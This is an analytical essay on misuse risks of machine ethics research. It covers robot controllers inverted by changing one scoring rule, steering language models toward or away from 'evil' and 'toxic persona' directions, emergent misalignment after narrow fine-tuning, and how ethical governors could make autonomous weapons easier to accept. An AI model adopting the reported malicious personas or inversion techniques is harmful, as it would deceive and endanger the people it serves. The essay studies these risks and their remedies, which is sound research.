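# Dual-use and misuse risks of openly published research on machine ethics

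## What machine ethics research publishes, and how it could be misused

Machine ethics is a research field that tries to build machines that can reason about ethical problems and act on their conclusions. It draws on computer science and moral philosophy. The machines include care robots, driverless cars, weapons, and software that only gives advice. Some authors call the field artificial morality or computational ethics.

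Machine ethics is a small and open field. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, searched eight library databases, followed up related work, and selected 49 papers describing 48 machines. Each paper had to implement a system, describe one in enough detail for implementation, or supply a language for coding ethical cases. They excluded purely theoretical work and papers about deliberately unethical behaviour, such as a lying program, so their list does not show how many people have built unethical machines. Researchers publish such work so that others can build on it, but some of those people may have aims the researchers would hate.

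### Ethical machines, in two senses

The field's usual classification of machines comes from the philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). An implicit ethical agent does no ethical reasoning itself, because its engineers built the ethical considerations into its design. The standard example is a cash machine, which must pay out the right amount, checks that the account holds the money, and often caps the daily withdrawal. An explicit ethical agent can identify the ethically relevant information in many different situations and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example, and Moor left open whether a machine could ever be a full ethical agent.

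He placed a weaker kind, the ethical impact agent, below these three. Its actions merely have good or bad consequences, as when a digital watch gets its owner to appointments on time. He thought research should aim at explicit agents, though in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) he conceded that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. The scheme is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses it against the European Union's AI Act.

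Moor also saw that some of his categories have unethical counterparts. A home computer infected with a virus that makes it send spam is an implicit unethical agent, a machine with a "built in vice". He gave no example of an explicit unethical agent. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, the roboticists Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) made one by changing a single line of code in a robot that had been helping a player in a shell game.

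In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) point out that "ethical" in Moor's term "implicit ethical agent" means that the machine behaves acceptably, while in "explicit ethical agent" it means that the machine deals with ethical questions, well or badly. They therefore distinguish ethically aligned machines, whose behaviour adequately preserves the interests and values of the people concerned, from machines with a capacity for ethical reasoning, which process information to solve ethical problems, though not necessarily through conscious thought.

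A machine can be ethically aligned without doing any ethical reasoning, as an ordinary cash machine is. A cash machine designed to steal its users' bank details also does no ethical reasoning, but it is not aligned. As an example of a machine that does reason ethically, Cave and colleagues use a care robot from work by Michael Anderson and his co-authors. The robot has a duty to protect a patient's health and a duty to respect the patient's autonomy, and these conflict when the patient refuses medicine. It uses supervised learning (generalising from examples that people have already labelled) to infer a rule for when health should take priority. By contrast, a machine that watches a patient by camera, estimates blood sugar and offers insulin at a fixed threshold has a hard factual problem but a trivial ethical one, since someone has already written the rule. On this account, ethical reasoning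 is useful only where nobody can write a fully specific rule in advance and the possible situations are too varied to list.

The ability to reason about ethics doesn't guarantee ethical behavior, or vice versa. Cave and colleagues make this point and note that all humans can reason about ethics but often behave unethically. The difference matters commercially and politically as well as philosophically. For example, a manufacturer may have shown only that its "ethical robot" reasons about ethics, while a buyer assumes that it behaves well.

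Winfield (2018) had come to question the wisdom of building what are, in Moor's terms, explicitly ethical robots, but he still held that designers must make every robot implicitly ethical by minimising the likelihood of ethical harm. On that view, the danger comes with giving robots the machinery for ethical reasoning, and ordinary safety engineering remains desirable.

### What the papers contain

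A reader who collects a few machine ethics papers can expect to find a control architecture, rules, code, training data, tests and some design for explaining decisions, though a single paper may not contain them all.

The architecture is the plan of the controller. Vanderelst and Winfield's architecture adds an Ethical Layer to a robot's existing controller. One module generates possible actions, another predicts what each would lead to for the robot and for the human, and a third scores the predicted outcomes against ethical rules. The layer can then enforce an action or block it. Much of this has no moral content. For example, a module that works out where a person is heading, and how she will respond if the robot points somewhere else, is just as useful for obstructing her.

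Rules are often the easiest part to copy. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a software agent with an "ethical policy", a strict ranking of abstract principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". Other components label each available action with the principles it would breach, and the agent takes the action that is least unethical by the ranking. Someone could keep this procedure but rank property above people, and the agent would follow the new ranking just as reliably.

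Leaving out a paper's code may do little to prevent misuse, because readers can sometimes reconstruct it from the text. Vanderelst and Winfield's preprint declares all data and code available under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence, but has placeholders where the web addresses should be. The text does include the scoring function, its parameter values and the threshold at which the layer steps in, which is enough for a competent programmer to rebuild the scoring routine.

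Training data in this field can be very compact. Charisi and colleagues discuss a system by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson that learns a general preference from cases, each comparing a more ethical action with a less ethical one. Integers record how far each action involves harm, benefit, respect for autonomy and so on. Someone who swapped the labels "more ethical" and "less ethical" could use the same cases to teach the opposite preference. Deleting selected cases, such as those that favour patients over hospitals, would be harder to spot.

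Researchers also publish tests, such as the ethical Turing test, in which a system and a human ethicist resolve the same dilemmas. The system passes if its choices are similar enough to the ethicist's. A developer who has the dilemmas could tune a product to them and advertise the pass, even though the result would not show how the product behaves in other situations.

Finally, machine ethics research publishes ideas for explanation modules. Charisi and colleagues suggest that a robot for assisted living could have a "Why did you do that?" button, which would make it explain its previous action, perhaps in synthesised speech. They also imagine a tool that lets a user ask what the robot would do in a given situation and watch its internal simulation run. These are good ideas for machines that report their real reasons, but a designer could add the same button to a controller whose stated reasons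 are quite different from the ones behind its action. Even without bad faith, an explanation may not match how the system works. Charisi and colleagues write that any human-friendly explanation of a sufficiently complex system has to be "a partially inaccurate simplification or a complete lie".

### Dual use, misuse and honest failure

The University of Illinois defines dual-use research as legitimate research that yields knowledge or technology usable for "benevolent or harmful purposes". Almost any research could fit this definition, so governments have worked with a narrower category. In a 2012 United States policy, "dual use research of concern" covers life sciences research that people could directly misapply to pose a significant threat. The policy is quoted in the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies.

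The American rules have since changed. The White House science office issued a new policy on July 20, 2026, which, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* page, defines its subject as the study or use of living organisms, viruses or their products. A paper on a care robot's decision rule falls outside that definition. Calling machine ethics research dual-use is therefore only a description and triggers no review under these policies.

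Misuse here means the deliberate use of a publication, a method or a system to cause harm or to get other people to accept harm. Charisi and colleagues use "abuse" to mean exploiting an AI system's capabilities to commit criminal acts. That definition is too narrow here, because a company or an army could use ethical features to win acceptance for a harmful programme without breaking any law.

Misuse is deliberate, unlike honest failure, in which an ethical machine behaves badly even though its designers and its operator (the person or organisation that deploys, commands or supervises it) want it to behave well. For example, it may not detect that a human is present, or it may infer a bad principle from imperfect examples. Cave and colleagues group malicious designers, hackers and coding errors together as things that can corrupt a moral reasoning system. That is reasonable when assessing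 how fragile such systems are, but assessing the effects of publication requires separating misuse from failure, because the remedies differ. Testing and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its stated requirements) help against failure. They do little against misuse, because the machine is working as its misuser intends, and if the requirements are harmful, verification only proves that the machine meets them.

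Some cases are only partly misuse. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversation, and withdrew it 16 hours later because users had trained it to make objectionable statements. The users misused Tay, but its design had also failed. In a milder example, children discover that driverless cars slow down for them and make a game of it. Charisi and colleagues class this as accidental manipulation, which seems right, since the children intend no harm even if annoyed passengers eventually get the safeguards disabled.

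In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of his subtypes fit published machine ethics research well. A data hazard comes from specific detail, so a set of labelled cases or a code repository could be one. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough to guide a skilled reader even without such detail. "Predict what people will do, then score the outcomes" might be one. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a particularly potent possibility that was already public. Vanderelst and Winfield's warning may be an attention hazard, as may any discussion of it. Bostrom did not try to weigh these hazards against the benefits of openness, and calling a paper an information hazard does not settle whether its authors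 should have published it.

### Three routes from publication to harm

The first route is inversion, in which someone reuses an ethical controller but changes its scoring rule so that it selects selfish or harmful actions. The machine then exploits people using the same predictions about their goals and movements that it needed to help them.

Legitimation means making a system or programme more acceptable by pointing to its ethical features, whether or not those features reduce harm. For example, the maker of an autonomous weapon might cite the ethical governor, a component the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed to block any lethal action that does not meet coded legal and ethical constraints.

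A machine that gives moral reasons for individual decisions can persuade an operator or a member of the public to go along with something they would otherwise have refused. Cave and colleagues worry that people could exploit machines with this ability to win acceptance for serious departures from ethical alignment.

The routes to misuse can combine. An inverted controller would be more dangerous if it also had a module that explained its actions fluently, and Cave and colleagues make much the same point about malicious machines in general.

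Inversion is a fairly familiar dual-use worry because it gives the misuser a power to do damage, as do Bostrom's examples of hazardous data, the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The power gained by inverting an ethical controller is modest, since it consists of predicting people and acting on the prediction. Legitimation and persuasion are more unusual because the misuser gains the appearance of restraint, which influences people who might otherwise have intervened, such as a legislator considering a ban or an operator who could switch the weapon off. The ethics module does not make the weapon more destructive, and if it works, the weapon may do less harm per mission.

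Inversion needs a publication's technical content, but legitimation may need only a title, a reputable author and a result that someone can quote in a brochure, so withholding the code would barely hinder it. Even a true and careful paper about a laboratory robot can lend credibility to a false belief about a product, and the better the paper, the more credibility it can lend. Bostrom's definition covers this only indirectly, because he deliberately excluded harms caused by false information, and here the harm comes from false conclusions that people draw from a true paper.

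Charisi and colleagues distinguish trust from ethics. Trust depends on how each person views a machine's behaviour, and people can view it wrongly. Moor's proposal for testing robots shows how easily the two can be confused. He thought the most credible way to judge a robot's ethical competence would be to ask it to justify its decisions. In his view, justifications at least as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers would establish its competence in that area of decision-making, but a machine built only to persuade could also pass this test.

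## How an ethical controller can be turned to harmful ends

An ethical controller is easy to invert in a laboratory. Vanderelst and Winfield changed the rule their shell-game robot used for ranking its options, which made it compete with the player in one experiment and trick the player into losing in another.

### The game and the controller

In a shell game, a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and a player bets on where it is. The laboratory version replaced the cups with two marked positions on the floor of a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. The experimenters called these positions response buttons, and a robot pressed one by moving onto it. The correct button counted as a reward and the wrong one as a penalty.

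A red Nao, a humanoid robot about 60 cm tall, stood in for the human player. In each trial the experimenters sent it toward either the correct or the wrong button, and it kept going unless the assistant, a blue Nao, pointed to the other button or blocked its path. The experimenters told the assistant at the start which button was correct. An overhead camera system tracked both robots and sent their positions to the computer that controlled them.

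The assistant's Ethical Layer ran about once a second. In each cycle, the generation module listed five possible actions: go to the left button, go to the right button, stay put and point left, stay put and point right, or do nothing.

The prediction module then took the player to be heading for whichever button was at the smaller angle to the player's direction of movement. For each of the five actions, it extended both robots' paths at their estimated speeds. If the paths came within half a metre of each other, it predicted that the robots would stop there, because both had obstacle avoidance. If the action was pointing, it assumed that the player would believe the assistant and walk to the indicated button. The module output a final position for each robot.

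The evaluation module scored each position with a sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(d − t)))

Here d is the predicted final distance, in metres, between a robot and the wrong button. The score reaches one half at distance t, here 0.25 metres, and β, here 10, controls how steeply the score rises. A robot standing on the wrong button has d = 0, so its score is 1/(1 + e^2.5), or about 0.08. If the correct button is 1 metre from the wrong one, a robot standing on the correct button scores 1/(1 + e^−7.5), or about 0.999.

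For every action, the module now had one score for the player and one for the assistant, and it had to turn them into a single value. Only the line of code that does this differed between the experiments:

- The ethical robot used the player's score.
- The competitive robot, also called "egoistic", used its own score.
- The aggressive robot used the player's score with a minus sign in front.

The layer then enforced the action with the highest value, as long as the highest and lowest values differed by more than 0.2.

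When the player is heading for the wrong button, the robot predicts that the player will score 0.08 if it does nothing and 0.999 if it points to the correct button. The ethical robot chooses the higher value, so it points. The aggressive robot makes the same predictions, but the minus sign changes the values to −0.08 and −0.999. The higher value is now −0.08, so it does nothing and lets the player lose.

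The formula also suggests why the ethical robot points to the correct button instead of blocking the way to the wrong one. If obstacle avoidance stopped a player half a metre short of the wrong button, the player would score about 0.92, which is good but slightly worse than 0.999.

### What the robots did

Each robot behaved as its scoring rule would lead one to expect.

| Scoring rule | Player starts towards the correct button | Player starts towards the wrong button |
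|---|---|---|
| Ethical: the player's score | Assistant does nothing, and the player wins | Assistant points to the correct button, and the player switches and wins |
| Competitive: the assistant's own score | Assistant goes to the correct button and blocks the player | Assistant goes to the correct button, and the player carries on to the wrong one |
| Aggressive: the player's score, negated | Assistant points to the wrong button, and the player switches and loses | Assistant does nothing, and the player loses |

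The competitive robot's blocking was a side effect, since its rule gave no value to the player's losing. The aggressive robot gained nothing from its tricks and never went to the correct button itself.

This is thin evidence about robots in general. The experimenters show three runs for each of the six combinations, which is enough to establish that a behaviour is possible but not how reliable it is. The possibility was never much in doubt, because they had programmed the player to obey any pointing gesture, written the assistant's prediction module on the assumption that the player would obey, and told the assistant the right answer. A person who lost twice by following a robot's advice would probably stop following it, and from then on the aggressive robot's predictions would be wrong.

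The game is also too simple to require prediction. Without predicting anything, an assistant that always pointed to the correct button would have helped the player just as well, and one that always pointed to the wrong button would have done as much damage as the aggressive robot. The competitive robot's task was even simpler, because it only had to walk to a button that the experimenters had already identified. All three robots ran the same prediction code, but the experiments can't show that the harmful ones depended on it.

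In the 2018 version, Vanderelst and Winfield themselves call the result "hardly surprising" because, they say, ethical and unethical behaviour require the same "cognitive machinery". The experiments are best read as an illustration of that argument, which must be justified independently of them.

### Does the ability to help always bring the ability to harm?

Vanderelst and Winfield argue that helping people and harming them both depend on predicting how an action will affect them and knowing what they want. They point out that harming people effectively takes knowledge of their weaknesses, preferences, desires and emotions, and that ethical robots will eventually need a basic understanding of all of these. An unscrupulous designer can use a robot with a better understanding to do more harm.

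The argument that controllers built like the Ethical Layer can be turned to harmful ends is close to a proof. Such a controller has a list of actions, predicts the outcome of each one and scores each prediction. Anyone who can find the action with the highest score can also find the one with the lowest. Improving the score doesn't prevent this, because a more accurate measure of human welfare also makes it easier to identify the actions that would reduce it most.

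However, the inverted controller can only choose the worst of the actions available to it. The aggressive robot could mislead the player because pointing was one of its five options, but it had no option to shove the player or lie about the rules. The score may also fail to distinguish minor harms from serious ones. For example, a care robot's score might fall to zero for any injury. The helpful version needs no finer scale because it tries to avoid all injuries, but an inverted version would treat a bruise and a broken hip as equally good results.

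Some designs are poorly suited to inversion. If an ethics module only vetoes actions that break a rule, and another component chooses among the rest, reversing the veto would restrict the machine to forbidden actions, but the module could not identify the worst of them. Someone misusing the machine would more likely just switch the veto off, leaving it no worse than if it had never had an ethics module.

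Charisi and colleagues, including Winfield, remarked in 2017 that the ethical and unethical behaviours of an AI system "are not necessarily symmetrical", but they did not develop the point. They added that when individually ethical rules combine in a particular way, a system can behave in ways nobody programmed or predicted. If that is right, changing the sign of one rule among many might produce incoherent behaviour rather than the opposite of the original behaviour. Such a system can be dangerous, but it is a poor tool for causing a specific harm.

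So "always" is too strong, at least if it means that every ethical machine contains an equally capable unethical one. But a machine doesn't have to be equally capable to be misused. A care robot that is trying to injure someone is still dangerous even if it can't tell a bruise from a broken hip.

Another objection is that much of the shared machinery isn't specific to ethics. A driverless car must detect pedestrians and predict where they will walk in order to brake for them. Someone who took control of the car could use those predictions whether or not it had an ethics module. This supports a reply by Cave and colleagues to Vanderelst and Winfield that many machines with no capacity for ethical reasoning are already vulnerable to error and corruption, and that refusing to build ethical reasoning into machines won't solve that problem. They also suggest that ethical reasoning might make existing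 systems more resilient.

Cave and colleagues don't treat this as a full answer, though. They accept that ethical reasoning may itself be especially vulnerable. If the technique that lets a machine reason morally is also easy to corrupt, they write, that would weigh heavily against the reasons for pursuing machine ethics.

The two versions of Vanderelst and Winfield's paper report the same experiments but make different recommendations. In August 2016 Winfield wrote on the website Robohub that the benefits of ethical robots far outweigh the risks, and that with driverless cars "we may have no choice". He proposed making hacking impossible, for instance by having each robot authenticate itself with a secure server. By 2018 he and Vanderelst thought that such measures would not stop the most determined hackers, and their doubts about explicitly ethical robots had come to include driverless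 cars.

The new argument was that an explicitly ethical machine concentrates its behaviour in a small number of rules, which makes it "uniquely vulnerable to cyber-attack". Hackers can also attack a car that has no explicit ethics, but on this view they would find it far harder to turn into a weapon. That is plausible for a controller that a single minus sign can make harmful. The argument is still untested, because the experimenters never tried to corrupt a robot without an ethics module. Testing it would require measuring how much work it takes to corrupt comparable machines with and without one.

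Security also conflicts with inspection. Charisi and colleagues want regulators to be able to read a robot's ethics. They imagine writing the rules into the machine in a standard "Ethics Markup Language", and say the script would need protection from hackers. They also suggest that the owner of a care robot might adjust its ethics settings, for example to get more privacy. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) consider adjustable settings dangerous because a user or support engineer could push the robot outside acceptable behaviour, by mistake or deliberately. They would rather hard-code the rules and deny both groups access to them.

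Whether keeping a robot's ethical rules in one readable place helps or hurts depends on who the misuser is. It is convenient for a hacker. But Vanderelst and Winfield also worry about a manufacturer that secretly builds in subtle unethical behaviour to exploit naive or vulnerable users, which they compare to the Volkswagen diesel emissions scandal of 2015. They know of no technical step that would prevent this. Readable rules would help against such a manufacturer, because an outsider could at least compare them with what the company had promised.

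### Control methods for language models

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights that developers adjust through training. No single line of code ranks outcomes for people, so a misuser can't just add a minus sign to make the model harmful. The nearest equivalent would be a training or control method that works as well for harmful ends as for good ones.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that some influential methods fit this description. They write about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that would do virtually all intellectual work much better than humans, and they admit that the matter is speculative. They call a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A system that faithfully helped a swindler would therefore be aligned in their sense, but not ethically aligned.

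Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a tradeoff between two dangers of very powerful AI. A misaligned system might take control away from humanity, while an aligned one would give enormous power to whoever directs it. They attribute to Friederich an earlier argument that derives the danger of misuse from the definition of alignment, because a completely aligned system does whatever its operators want. They deny that the definition alone proves this. If a system were aligned with the goals of everyone who has moral claims, there would be no outsiders whose interests it could ignore. Alignment also comes in degrees. And a system might match its operators' current goals without following later changes in them, which would make it unreliable for a long criminal plan.

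Whether a method for making a model more ethical can also make it less ethical may depend on the technique. In representation engineering, developers insert a pattern into the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They can use this to make its output more honest or less power-seeking, but also to make it less honest. The technique requires access to the activations, so only the developer can use it on a closed model, but anyone with the skill can use it on a model whose weights are public.

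In the usual version of learning from feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, developers train a separate reward model on those people's preferences, and the reward model then guides further training of the language model. Nothing in the procedure requires the preferences to be good. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which describes a variant in which a language model supplies the feedback, acknowledges the method's dual-use potential.

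Even well-meant use of the technique can help people misuse a model. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model more likely to give accurate dangerous information to someone who asks for it. Training for harmlessness makes this less likely, but attacks on safety training are common and developers have not stopped them all. This kind of misuse requires only a harmful request, whereas making the robot aggressive required a new scoring rule.

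Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think robustness research may be an exception. It aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when inputs are unfamiliar or hostile, and does not try to change the system's goals, so they see no comparably direct path from it to misuse. They note the drawback that nobody could redirect a perfectly robust system if its original goals were bad. Corrigibility, the ability of people to correct a system from outside, has the reverse drawback, because whoever can correct the system can also repurpose it.

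### Steering a model towards bad behaviour and back

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Researchers extract it using a plain-language description of the trait. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), for example, the definition of the evil persona begins with "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans". Someone who wants to detect or reduce evil behaviour has to describe it first, much as Vanderelst and Winfield had to tell their robot which button was wrong.

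Researchers steer a model by adding a multiple of the direction v to its activations h as it runs, so the model continues with h + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it.

Much of the evidence about such directions comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned (trained further) on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that they found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but only 6% on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

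That last contrast may not always hold. In Nadaf's own test on a smaller model, the insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for the versions with the educational framing.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the effect also occurs with training data other than code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and produce correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on any set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while training on the correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model's suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

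The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret, to find out what had changed inside the model. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training, then narrowed these to the ten with the strongest control over misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to text in which morally questionable characters speak. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down suppressed misbehaviour in the models that the bad training had misaligned.

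In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments on four open-weight models and describe their work as dual-use research. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers produced misalignment rates between 17 and 35%. Steering a single feature produced a rate of 62% in the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, without any harmful training. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the most effective feature produced a rate of only 16%, below the 25% from fine-tuning. Steering could also reduce the rate in misaligned models to about 1%.

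These rates come from eight questions and an automated judge, and the models are fairly small. Even with these limits, the results are good evidence that researchers can move the same model towards or away from malicious behaviour with the same kind of tool.

But Vetter and colleagues found that the features that most strongly caused misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably reverse it. Some of the best remedies used other features. For example, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut Gemma 2's misalignment rate after the medical training from 27.5% to 1.25%. These results give some experimental support to the remark that ethical and unethical behaviour need not be symmetrical.

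Research on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, provides similar evidence. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for critical roles such as a sceptic or a judge were 68% as effective in one model, and 98% in another, as a vector built specifically to reduce sycophancy, although they had quite different directions. This difference does not prove that the vectors work through different mechanisms, and the method is untested on other forms of misalignment. Still, the result suggests that a developer can make a model flatter people less by making it more critical, without isolating a direction for flattery.

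Bad behaviour can also take more forms than it could in the shell game. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models across thirteen training datasets and eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, and warns that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment may be misaligned in entirely different ways. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe emergent misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. Wang and colleagues noticed that their models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Someone who corrupts a model with narrow training may therefore get a kind of misbehaviour that doesn't serve their purpose.

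### Where the harmful behaviour comes from

The evidence is mostly against the idea that training a model to be ethical gives it the capacity for malice, so these results do not strongly support Vanderelst and Winfield. Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became misaligned to a similar degree. They also used reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded bad answers, on two versions of the reasoning model o3-mini. The version trained without safety data became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. At least in these experiments, safety training was not the source of the harmful behaviour, and with o3-mini it seems to have offered some protection.

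The harmful personas probably come from pretraining, the training on large amounts of text that comes before any safety training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows vectors for evil and sycophancy through this stage and finds that most of the change happens early. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. Many of these were about villains, domination and coercive control. They could not show that such documents had created the features, partly because the models' actual training data isn't public.

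Nadaf's experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. In a model with no harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf found a small set of directions that separated a reckless speaker from a cautious one across four unrelated subjects. Adding them to the model's activations raised the rate of misaligned answers to 45.4%. Blocking them throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced the rate from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. However, these results come from one single-author preprint and a single model. That model had already been through instruction training, so the directions could have arisen at that stage.

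Part of the inversion argument therefore applies to language models. Methods for finding and adjusting a moral trait can weaken it as well as strengthen it, and publishing them lets anyone do either. The stronger claim, that making a machine ethical is what makes an unethical one possible, does not fit the evidence, because a language model learns villainous characters from ordinary text whether or not anyone later tries to improve its morals. Vanderelst and Winfield's robot, by contrast, could predict and mislead the player only because its designers had built it to help.

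The same findings are useful for defence. Wang and colleagues took the model they had made misaligned by training it on insecure code and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Using correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5%. They also found that the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while their ordinary test still showed no misalignment, so a developer could use it as an early warning. They caution that this kind of misalignment may be unusually easy to repair, and that some of the broader misbehaviours did not fully go away.

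Prevention can have drawbacks too. When Nadaf blocked the persona directions during training, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. That behaviour was bad advice, so losing it did no harm, but a developer who used the same method as a precaution during ordinary training might lose something useful. All of these remedies depend on the person who controls the model wanting it to behave well, and someone who wants to misuse a private copy of the weights has no reason to apply them.

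## How ethical constraints can make autonomous weapons easier to accept

Legitimation happens when people accept a weapon because it has an ethical controller, and it doesn't require anyone to tamper with the controller. The most developed example is the architecture around the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology designed for robots that could kill without a person approving each shot.

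According to Communications of the ACM, Arkin proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 from it over three years, but it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department intended to use the system. Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes the goal as an artificial "conscience" that would keep a robot within the laws of war (the international rules on how armies may fight) and its rules of engagement (a force's orders about when it may fire).

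### How the ethical governor decides

The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. Arkin named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits. When the software proposes an attack, the governor can allow it, change the weapon or the aim, or block the attack.

The governor needs four inputs: the proposed attack, the robot's perception of the scene, any intelligence from a military data network, and a set of constraints. The perception software must label each possible target, for example as a combatant or noncombatant, and give each label a numerical certainty. A reasoning module then turns the data into simple logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".

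A constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation. Prohibitions come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement and describe attacks the robot must not make. Obligations come from the rules of engagement and describe targets it must attack, such as enemy convoys. Each constraint has a logical form that a computer can evaluate. The constraint protecting cultural property, for instance, forbids an attack if the robot has identified a target and that target is near a cultural landmark.

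The robot may attack only under five conditions:

1. A human has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility, and the attack is militarily necessary.
2. The robot's certainty about the target's identity is above a threshold for the mission.
3. No prohibition applies.
4. At least one obligation applies.
5. The robot has a way of attacking that causes an acceptable amount of damage.

The robot is designed to hold its fire if no obligation applies, even when nothing forbids the attack. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) argues that permission alone is not enough for a robot to kill, and that specifying the required targets beforehand makes it easier to assign responsibility.

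The damage check is meant to apply proportionality, the legal principle that armies must weigh expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. The governor starts with the most effective weapon. It tries every release position that would destroy the target, discards those that would break a prohibition, and estimates the "carnage" (casualties and damage to buildings) for the rest. If even the least destructive position would cause too much, the governor moves to a less effective weapon and searches again, and if no weapon passes, the robot doesn't fire.

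The search stops at the first acceptable weapon, so it may not find the least harmful one. In the prototype's invented figures, a 500-pound bomb was 90% effective against a small convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire missile was 20% effective and endangered civilians within 20 feet. The governor would evaluate the missile only if every position for the bomb was forbidden or too destructive.

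Someone also has to rate the target's importance from 1 to 5. The governor allows no collateral damage at 1, low damage at 2, medium damage at 3 or 4, and high damage at 5. Arkin's group called these values purely hypothetical. Still, a design like this lets whoever sets the rating relax the limit on collateral damage without changing any ethical rule. At 5, the only remaining limits are the prohibitions, such as the one on attacking hospitals.

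### What the operator accepts and can override

The governor permits no attack until a human has accepted responsibility for the mission through a second component, the responsibility advisor. In the prototype, the operator logs in with a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, which the software checks against a server. The operator then picks a mission from a list that a commander has approved and reads its obligations one at a time in plain language, along with relevant news cases and laws of war. The advisor next shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the constraints to the governor.

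The design also includes an override, which works by reversing the governor's decision.

| Governor's decision | Operator overrides? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Don't fire | No | The robot cannot fire |
| Don't fire | Yes | The robot can fire despite the governor's objection |
| Fire | No | The robot fires |
| Fire | Yes | The robot cannot fire |

The operator can stop an attack at once from the console, but allowing an attack that the governor has forbidden takes two people with separate codes, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must read an explanation of each prohibition that the attack would break and tick it off. The system then reports the override to higher authorities, including military lawyers and international bodies.

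Arkin and colleagues justify such an override with an argument from the just-war theorist Michael Walzer, who thought that leaders facing an imminent catastrophe might have to break the laws of war and bear the guilt for it. They want only humans to make that choice. But they generally advise against using the override and say that "it may be wise to omit it entirely from the design", so that the system can err only by not firing.

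The published design describes two different weapons with ethical governors, but two officers can remove the restraint on only one of them. A legislator told only that the army was buying a weapon with an ethical governor wouldn't know which one it was.

The advisor was also a reply to philosophers such as Robert Sparrow, who had argued that using fully autonomous robots is unethical because someone must be responsible for any war crime, and it would be unjust to hold the commanding officer responsible. Arkin and colleagues believe that explicit acceptance of responsibility makes this problem solvable, though they admit it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve every such problem.

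Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn, because their operators can no longer predict what they will do. Arkin and colleagues answer that their ethical components use explicit rules that people can inspect. One component can tighten or change those rules based on experience, but only between missions and after telling the operator. This is a fair answer for the governor, but it doesn't cover perception. A modern weapon would very probably use machine learning to tell combatants from civilians, and if it mislabels someone, the governor will misapply its rules even though people can inspect them.

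### What happened in simulation

Arkin's group demonstrated the system in MissionLab, the laboratory's software for planning and simulating robot missions. In one scenario, a simulated drone found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery, inside the area where its mission allowed attacks. Its controller proposed an attack. The governor suppressed it because the prohibition on attacking cultural property applied, and the drone continued its mission.

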